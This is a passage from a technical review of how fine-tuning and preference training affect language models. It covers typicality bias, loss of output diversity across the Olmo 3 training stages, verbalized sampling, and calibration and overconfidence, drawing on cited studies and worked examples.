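The first part is the answer's real quality, and α is the strength of the bias.

To estimate α, they used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. They tested whether the response with the higher average log probability per token also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above it raised a response's predicted chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

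They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and scored them with five smaller models. The preferred response was more probable in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. These figures are weaker evidence about human taste because the datasets mostly lack separate correctness ratings, so the preferred responses may have been more probable simply because they were better. The preferences in one dataset, UltraFeedback, also came from GPT-4.

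Even the HelpSteer result may overstate the bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, relevance and completeness, and a base model may assign a higher probability to the clearer one. Some of α could therefore reflect real differences in quality.

If the bias exists, the formula for π\* determines its effect. Because exp((α/β) · log π_ref(y)) equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, the target becomes

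π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among answers of equal quality, the last term is constant, so training raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose three equally good answers have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so the power is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, so the most likely answer becomes more likely even though it is rated no better than the others.

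Sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1/3 would give the same result, since dividing log probabilities by 1/3 multiplies them by 3. Lowering the temperature token by token is not quite equivalent, because the software rescales the probabilities at every step.

The measured α can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, the power would then be about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and it would reach 6.7 only if β were 0.001. The bias could be trivial or severe, depending on β and the length of the answers. The derivation also treats the base model as the reference, although the usual reference is an SFT model.

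### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the prompt can recover much of the lost variety. With verbalized sampling, a user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five jokes and the probability of each. The researchers reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any request, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution contains several different answers.

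The researchers asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". Three stories from the ordinary prompt all opened with a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story was about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, another was about the death of the last star, and a third was about a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised an automatic measure of diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level with ordinary prompts. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1, very similar, to 4, very dissimilar:

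| | One answer | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. The larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones. The basic version of the method also hurt quality more in the smaller models.

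The results show that tuned models retain many answers that they rarely give, and may also retain information about roughly how common those answers are. When asked to name a US state, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the states, the average over ten trials closely matched how often each name appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. This does not prove that the base model's distribution survives intact, because a model could have learned that people write about California more than Wyoming in the same way that it learned other facts. The random sampling experiments described earlier found that a tuned model can describe a distribution without being able to sample from it.

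### Comparing the two explanations

The objective and the training process can concentrate probability even without biased raters. In the test with 1 and 2, a program assigned the rewards, and the model still lost one of its two answers.

Typicality bias could still explain which answers become more common after tuning. If it were the main cause, tuned models would mostly produce the answers that were already most likely under the base model, and a higher temperature over whole answers would reverse the effect. The stock openings about Elara seem to fit this prediction, but the number-choosing experiment described earlier does not, because the base models' answers did not indicate which numbers the tuned models would choose most often. Arbitrary differences in reward, amplified by a weak penalty, would fit that result better.

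The success of verbalized sampling doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because asking for several answers should restore variety whether the raters, the objective or both caused the collapse.

Neither explanation can account for all of the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from the base Llama 3.1 70B model and from the Tülu 3 models trained from it. With ordinary prompts, diversity fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after SFT and to 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss occurred before any preference training.

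A direct test of typicality bias would train two copies of a model with the same β, one on ordinary preference pairs and the other on pairs whose responses are equally probable under the base model. If the second copy kept much more of its variety, the raters' bias would explain most of the loss in the first. Zhang and colleagues leave removing such biases from reward models to future work.

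## Which training stage removes diversity: the Olmo 3 checkpoints

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022), published by the AI company Conjecture, a researcher writing as Janus reported that text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's tuned models, kept giving almost the same answers. Asked whether bugs are real, it nearly always replied that there was no one answer. Asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97. Janus blamed RLHF but later added a correction saying that OpenAI had not used it on that model. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from the same company, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) and found that a model's summaries were less varied after RLHF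 than after SFT alone.

That comparison started from a model that had already been through SFT, so it could not show how much diversity SFT had removed. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity at every stage of Olmo 3's post-training. SFT caused nearly all the loss in one line of models, DPO caused a large loss in another, and the training data seem to explain much of the difference.

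### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, to summarise Reddit posts. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and 16 from the RLHF model built on it. The RLHF summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning. A measure of whether the summaries implied or contradicted one another showed no meaningful difference. Early tests on general instructions also showed no meaningful difference, possibly because the metrics suit short texts and RLHF models write longer ones.

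When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, both diversity and quality fell, although the formula for π\* in the previous section implies that a stronger penalty should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. Their runs may not have reached the target, but strengthening the penalty evidently does not reliably preserve diversity.

### Four measures of diversity

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, usually for 500 prompts per task, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. When a model wrote out its reasoning before answering, they measured only the final answer.

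| Metric | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| EAD | Variety of words and phrases | 0 to 1, higher is more varied |
| SBERT | Difference in meaning | 0 for the same meaning, about 1 for unrelated answers |
| NLI | Logical relations between answers | 0 if they imply each other, 1 if neutral, above 1 if they tend to contradict each other |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different answers | 1 to 16 |

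EAD, or expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in the whole set of answers. For each sequence length it computes

EAD = U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

where U is the number of distinct sequences, T is the total number and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of distinct items that T random draws from V options would give on average. It corrects for length, since longer texts inevitably repeat more.

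The SBERT score uses a separate network to turn each answer into a vector, and equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. The NLI score uses a natural language inference classifier to estimate the probability that one sentence implies another, minus the probability that it contradicts the other. The score is 1 minus the average of these differences. The classifier compares sentences by their position in each answer, so two answers that make the same points in a different order can look unrelated.

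The Vendi score is computed from the matrix of cosine similarities between answers. It is the exponential of the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, after the matrix is divided by the number of answers. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so they count as 1.38 answers. The Vendi score and the SBERT measure use the same vectors, so agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

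### The loss at each stage

Olmo 3 has three lines of post-trained models. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in the SBERT score at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 tasks.

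| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The same training stages removed different shares of diversity from Think and Instruct, so the training method alone does not determine the loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the SFT data. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from a broader set of sources, including several GPT models.

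The developers trained Instruct from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, which complicates the comparison. That checkpoint had kept 38% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's own SFT raised that to 62%, DPO cut it to 39%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 34%. The −38 in the table is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT, the first of which removed 62 points and the second of which restored 24.

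This strengthens the case that data matters in one respect, because the same method lowered diversity with one dataset and raised it with the other, on 13 of the 15 tasks. But no checkpoint shows what Instruct's data would have done to the base model directly. The two datasets also differ in more than the number of sources, since Instruct's examples omit the reasoning and include function calls. A cleaner test would keep the prompts and format the same and vary only the number of models that wrote the answers.

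DPO had a larger effect on Instruct even in relative terms, removing over a third of its remaining diversity, compared with about a tenth of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model has collapsed, the chosen and rejected answers are both close to what it already writes, so training on them changes little. They did not test this, and the preference data also differed between the two lines.

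The averages hide large differences between tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, SFT accounted for 73 points of Instruct's loss and DPO for 4. On CRUXEval, which asks models to predict the output of a program, SFT accounted for 9 points and DPO for 63. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points and reinforcement learning then removed 37. A developer who measured only one of these tasks could attribute the loss to SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, depending on the task.

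The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't reduce diversity, because these models also changed much less than Instruct and Think in other ways. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. They were no better than the base model at writing stories, for which they had received no reward. The rewards involved no preference judgements, so RL-Zero doesn't test what RLHF would do to a base model.

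Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out the reasoning makes Think's answers less varied. They inserted an empty reasoning block so that the model skipped that step. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 points, but the answers were no more varied. They conclude that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights and that skipping the reasoning does not restore diversity on any task. But in their own results, summaries became more varied without reasoning, with the SBERT score rising from 0.16 to 0.32 for Reddit posts and from 0.09 to 0.22 for one set of news articles. The summaries also got much worse, so the added variety may not have been useful.

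### Varied words, similar meanings

The four metrics disagree most sharply about creative writing. These are the scores for stories written from short prompts:

| | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD (words) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SBERT (meaning) | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| NLI (logic) | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Post-training more than tripled diversity as measured by EAD but removed almost two thirds of it as measured by SBERT. Both can be true because a model can tell the same story in different words. One version might begin with a widow who finds her husband's letters in the attic, and another with a bereaved woman who opens a trunk of notes from her late spouse. The two openings share hardly any phrases, so EAD is high, but their SBERT vectors are close together, so SBERT diversity is low.

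Repetition within each story probably also contributes. EAD pools the phrases from all 16 answers, so a base model that gets stuck repeating a sentence, as base models often do at low temperatures, scores badly even if every story is about something different. When Karouzos and colleagues used the base model's recommended settings, with a temperature of 1, its EAD for stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36, while its SBERT score rose only from 0.54 to 0.59. Part of the apparent gain in vocabulary after tuning may therefore be a drop in repetition.

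The small change in NLI may mean either that the stories still describe different events or that the classifier finds few logical relations between any two pieces of fiction. On questions about contested values, Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, although their SBERT score had fallen by 78%. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the answers reflected several viewpoints or were just inconsistent.

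The same model can therefore look collapsed, unchanged or more varied than before, depending on the metric. Lexical metrics are particularly risky for diagnosing collapse, because better writing can raise their scores while the ideas converge.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

When a model stops making mistakes, its answers become less varied, which is usually desirable. To separate this effect from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed the SBERT score twice, once for all 16 answers and once for only the correct ones. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column, calculated from these scores, is the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

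| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share of loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Many different answers can satisfy them, and the base model's correct answers were almost as varied as its answers overall, so removing failures explains little of the loss of diversity. On HumanEval, most of the base model's variety came from its errors, and its correct programs were already similar. MBPP, another set of short programming problems, falls in between.

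For Think, the same calculation gives 95% for IFEval and 65% for MBPP. The paper's text gives 83.4% and 38%, which do not match its table of scores. The 38% may be the share of the loss due to removing errors, which would leave 62% for genuine narrowing, close to the calculated 65%. Using the 65% figure, most of the loss on MBPP was narrowing among working programs.

Even these shares are approximate. A prompt needs at least two correct answers to get a score for correct answers, so each model's average leaves out the prompts it nearly always fails. The base model solved MBPP problems 19% of the time and Instruct 38%, so the two averages probably cover different problems. Comparing the models only on prompts that both can solve would remove this mismatch.

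The variety that remains among correct answers is useful in practice. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several answers and take the most frequent one. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied. A majority vote over 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by 7.

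### Tuned models can give more distinct good answers

Someone who wants many usable ideas may care more about the number of different good answers than about the variety of all answers. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) call the first quantity effective semantic diversity, and find in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that preference tuning tends to increase it.

Llama-based models wrote programs for 108 open-ended tasks, each of which specified an input format but not what the program should do with it. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned an output on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if their outputs differed on at least one test input. Comparing outputs avoids relying on another network to judge what a program means.

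Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models produced more duplicates among their valid programs than SFT models did, but also produced enough additional valid programs that the number of different ones still rose. For example, suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, of which 10 are valid and all 10 are different. If 28 are valid after preference tuning, but they include only 16 different programs, the user still has six more to choose from. In the study, most of the gain came from models trained with reinforcement learning. DPO's improvement over SFT on code was not statistically significant.

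The size of the gain is uncertain because the pairwise score, as the paper defines it, counts a working program and a broken one as different. If half of a model's 32 programs were broken and the other half all did the same thing, 52% of the pairs would count as different, even though the model had produced only one distinct working program.

For stories, an AI judge rated quality and similarity, and the score multiplied the difference between two stories by the quality of both. Preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models, but their stories were less diverse when quality was ignored. The improvement therefore depends on how quality is weighed against diversity, and multiplying the ratings is only one way to do that.

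These results are compatible with those from Olmo 3. Preference tuning can make a single request more likely to succeed but repeated requests less informative. This may help a user who needs ten working programs, but a researcher studying the variety of stories a model might write will find a narrower range.

### Models that are too varied

Comparing a tuned model with its base model shows a change in diversity, but not whether the new level is too low. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, used human answers as the standard instead. They measured the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

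C = Σ p²

The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and a ratio below 1 means its outputs are too varied (over-dispersed). Suppose 50%, 30% and 20% of people choose three survey answers, while a model gives them probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. The collision probabilities are 0.38 for people and 0.82 for the model, so R is about 2.1.

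The researchers asked four small tuned models, two of Google's Gemma models and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, to answer questions from three opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while Qwen3.5-2B was close to the human level. On programming problems, both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too varied. The medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.64.

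The programming result may overstate over-dispersion, because the human programs were all accepted solutions while the models' programs only had to parse as Python. Some of the extra variety in the Qwen models may have come from programs that did not solve the problem. The Olmo 3 study addresses this difficulty by filtering for correct answers.

More training on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. Beyond about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B reached a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the human and model collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. So if SFT fits the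 human answers closely enough, the model's diversity must be close to the human level.

A model with a ratio of 1 can still be poorly calibrated. If the model in the example gave the three answers probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, it would match human diversity exactly while favouring the least popular answer.

### Larger models and larger losses

Size seems to affect diversity in opposite ways in base and tuned models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. The models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". An AI judge gave each story one-word labels for eight attributes, such as location, genre and the main character's name, and the researchers computed the entropy of the labels.

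Story diversity increased with model size in base models but decreased in tuned models, so the gap between them grew. The researchers credit an earlier benchmark, NoveltyBench, with first reporting this trend. Asking for several different stories in one conversation raised diversity but did not close the gap. With that method, Llama's diversity stayed roughly constant as model size increased, instead of declining.

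Shypula and colleagues found the opposite trend, with somewhat higher effective diversity in larger models. Differences in how the studies measure diversity probably explain much of the disagreement. Larger models produce more valid programs and better stories, which raises a diversity score that includes quality but does not in itself raise the entropy of story labels.

Springer and colleagues suggest that large models collapse more because they fit the SFT data more closely. In their own training runs, models that fitted the data better or were trained on more examples wrote less varied stories. This seems to conflict with the survey experiments, where more data eventually brought models close to human diversity. The results differ because more examples teach a model the range of answers in its training data, which is wide for a diverse survey population and narrow for polished assistant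 answers.

They also tested the idea by changing the training. During pretraining, they put short labels, such as the topic and the people involved, in front of each document. During SFT, they trained the model to write responses that matched the labels, but not to predict the labels. Given a request, the tuned model generated labels and then wrote a response to fit them. On the story task, this closed about 85% of the gap between tuned and base models at 2.5 billion parameters. This experiment is better evidence for the role of SFT data than a comparison of released models, because the researchers changed what the model could learn from the data. It involved no preference fine-tuning, so it does not show that DPO or RLHF narrows a model for the same reason.

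### How to diagnose mode collapse

The right reference for judging a model's diversity depends on the question. Measuring what training changed requires comparison with the base model, while a simulated survey should be compared with a human population. For an arithmetic problem, the outputs should all give the same final answer, though they may reach it in different ways.

The models should answer the same prompts under the same sampling settings, and it is worth repeating the test with each developer's recommended settings. In the Olmo 3 study, using the base model's recommended temperature of 1 would have raised its average SBERT score from 0.32 to 0.37, far too little to explain a 62% loss. The study's check on length is less convincing. Karouzos and colleagues show that tasks with answers of similar length can differ greatly in diversity, but this doesn't rule out length as the cause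 of a difference between models. That would require comparing the models' answers of similar length to the same prompts.

Next-token entropy is not enough to measure diversity, even with matched prompts. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, did not favor 97 as its predecessor had, and that entropy showed no consistent pattern across models. A commenter objected that a model could have many options at every word and still end every story with a wedding party. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates diversity of wording from diversity of meaning and finds that SFT and reward-based tuning affect them differently. A test should therefore sample complete answers and measure both kinds of diversity, preferably with people reading some of the answers to check the automatic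 scores.

Comparing repeated answers to one prompt can also miss a habit that appears across prompts, such as giving every essay the same structure. Kirk and colleagues tested for this by taking one summary per post and comparing them across posts. RLHF reduced diversity across posts too, though by much less. Using the same reward model to choose the best of 16 SFT summaries did not reduce it on the measures of wording and meaning, so the reward model alone could not explain the loss.

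For tasks with right and wrong answers, the test should report diversity among all answers and among correct answers, using prompts that every model can solve. For open-ended tasks, it should report quality and diversity separately, because a combined score can rise while the range of ideas shrinks.

Identifying which training stage removes diversity requires checkpoints from each stage and a record of which checkpoint each run started from. Even then, the result applies only to a particular combination of method and data. To isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning, a developer could start two runs from the same SFT checkpoint and train one on preference pairs and the other only on the chosen answers from those pairs. Any extra loss of diversity in the first run would then come from learning the preference rather than from seeing more polished text.

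## What happens to calibration, from GPT-4 to reasoning models

Base models tend to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and their tuned versions tend to be overconfident. Experimental results on the cause are less consistent. SFT caused most of the loss of calibration in one early study but restored calibration in a recent one. Preference fine-tuning did almost no harm in some cases and caused many confident errors in others, depending on the model and the length of training.

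### Measuring calibration error

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and 70 of them are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 25 percentage points, a calibration error of 0.25. To measure the error over a whole test, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

ECE stands for expected calibration error, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. If the same model also gives 300 answers with 60% confidence and 180 of them are right, that bin has no gap, and the ECE over all 400 answers is 0.0625.

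A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is no help in finding mistakes. For example, a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

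A model's confidence can be measured in several ways, which often disagree. One measure is the probability of the answer's tokens. Another is a percentage or phrase the model writes to express its confidence. A third, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct.

### Early findings

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed lettered options, the largest base models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

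"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports a brief side experiment in which a model trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. Since one temperature worked for all three, RLHF had probably sharpened the model's probabilities by a similar amount on each. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that changing the temperature can't repair.

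OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted confidence against accuracy before and after post-training. The base model was close to perfectly calibrated, and the tuned model was less so. The comparison does not separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT. Developers seem to have stopped publishing such comparisons. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine newer model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Most of the later evidence comes from small open models.

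*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF separately in Meta's LLaMA-7B. Instruction tuning, a form of SFT, generally made calibration worse, and more passes over the data made it worse still. Machine-written examples harmed calibration more than the same number of human-written ones, and the researchers attribute this to the human data being more diverse. Adding RLHF after instruction tuning did not make calibration significantly worse.

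That last result is weak evidence that RLHF doesn't harm calibration. The RLHF run trained only a small set of added weights, which also limited the damage from instruction tuning in the same study. GPT-4, rather than people, ranked the answers, and the model was already miscalibrated when RLHF began.

### What one temperature can undo

Training can raise a model's original probabilities to a power and rescale them (see the section on optimising for preferences). Suppose a base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.5. Raising the probabilities to the power 2.5 increases the ratio to 2.76, so the tuned model gives the answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. A temperature of 2.5 reverses this by raising the tuned probabilities to the power 1/2.5 and rescaling them, which returns them to 0.6 and 0.4.

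The repair works only if tuning had the same effect on every question. The table shows the result of applying a temperature of 2.5 to four cases that all start from probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Effect of tuning | Tuned model | At temperature 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Power of 2.5 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
| Power of 5 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.69 / 0.31 |
| None | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.46 |
| Power of 2.5, order reversed | 0.27 / 0.73 | 0.40 / 0.60 |

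In the second case the model is still overconfident, and in the third it has become underconfident. In the fourth it still prefers the wrong answer, because changing the temperature doesn't change how the model ranks the answers. Applying a single temperature to questions with two options also leaves their order by confidence unchanged. If a model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, adjusting the temperature can lower its average confidence to match its accuracy, but it can't help identify the mistakes.

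The fix also applies only to reading the probabilities of answer options. Generating whole texts at a temperature of 2.5 would produce many odd tokens.

### Confident errors at each training stage

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU exam questions. Each tuned model was tested both with its chat template and with the plain prompt given to the base model. The figures are ECEs computed from the probabilities of the answer letters.

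| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, tuning added 0.13 to the calibration error and the template added another 0.03, even though accuracy rose at both steps. Most of the increase therefore comes from the changed weights. The increase was smaller in the larger model of each family.

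In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed the Tülu 3 models, which are built on Llama 3.1 8B, from one training stage to the next. They asked the models 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last two columns below are calculated from their results, and the final one gives the effective number of options for the first token of the answer.

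| Stage | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong | First-token options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 38 |
| SFT | 258 | 8% | 17 |
| DPO | 621 | 12% | 9 |
| RLVR | 852 | 13% | 7 |

The number of confident errors rose more than thirteenfold, partly because the model became confident more often. Confident answers, right or wrong, went from 7% of the total to 28%. The share of confident answers that were wrong also roughly tripled. This rise from stage to stage is better evidence of overconfidence than the error rate alone, since answers were about three tokens long throughout. The confidence measure averages over tokens, and an answer of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of only 0.86 as a whole, so an error rate above 5% does not by itself show overconfidence.

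The measure became unreliable when answer length changed. In a second series of models, based on Mistral 7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model had begun to answer in full sentences, and the many ordinary words in them pulled the average probability below 0.95.

The exact counts are less reliable than the trend. Huang and colleagues give 38 confident errors for the base Llama 3.1 8B in one table and 63 in another. Their tables are also inconsistent about whether instruction tuning raised or lowered the same models' accuracy.

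They suggest that DPO produces overconfidence because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens, so training keeps pushing them apart. To test this, they trained an already tuned Mistral 7B on the same preference pairs for up to ten passes. Confident errors went from 1,615 before training to 1,630 after one pass and 2,409 after eight. Between the first pass and the eighth, the ECE rose from 0.28 to 0.39 and accuracy fell by about four points. When they capped the gap, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and kept its accuracy.

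This is the most direct evidence here that preference training can itself cause overconfidence, because the data and the starting model stayed the same. It also suggests that one pass over a small set of preference pairs may do little harm to a model that is already overconfident, which fits the RLHF result of Zhu and colleagues.

Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree does not reliably expose confident errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question that had produced one, 68% of the tuned models' errors kept recurring. A detector based on disagreement in meaning between samples had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51, close to chance, for tuned ones.

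### Three methods on the same data

SFT rewards accurate probabilities in a way that reinforcement learning does not. Take a set of yes-or-no questions on which "yes" is right 70% of the time, and suppose the model has no way to tell which ones. If p is the probability it gives to "yes", its average loss in SFT is

−0.7 · ln p − 0.3 · ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7, the calibrated value. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. A KL penalty pulls the optimum back towards the reference model, but not necessarily far. If the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and β is 0.1, the target is 0.99.

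Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested this reasoning by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data, which covered the seven benchmarks they then tested it on. They measured confidence by the probabilities of the labels on classification tasks, and on the other tasks by the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC of confidence |
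|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and DPO degrade calibration, but both lowered the ECE in this experiment. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison tests which method repairs an overconfident model and can't show which would damage a calibrated one. They attribute the small improvements to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence even though confidence stayed sharpened.

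The sharpening makes confidence harder to use as a control. In one application, the software looked up documents only when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of cases that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to zero or one. With the SFT model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

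The benefit of SFT here is consistent with the harm that Zhu and colleagues found, because a model learns the frequencies in its SFT data. Xie and colleagues' data closely matched the test questions and included examples of judging whether an answer was right. A model trained on general assistant data learns different frequencies, such as how often a polished answer begins with a direct assertion, and these may not match how often such answers are true.

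### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reasoning models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, in its non-thinking mode, on mathematics problems. Over about 120 training steps, the model's average confidence on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence varied less between answers.

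After RLVR, accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks rose from 49% to 60%, and the ECE based on token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248, an improvement in calibration by that measure. But a measure restricted to bins where confidence exceeded accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so the model was more overconfident in those bins. The AUROC of its confidence also fell from 0.80 to 0.75, so its confidence was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

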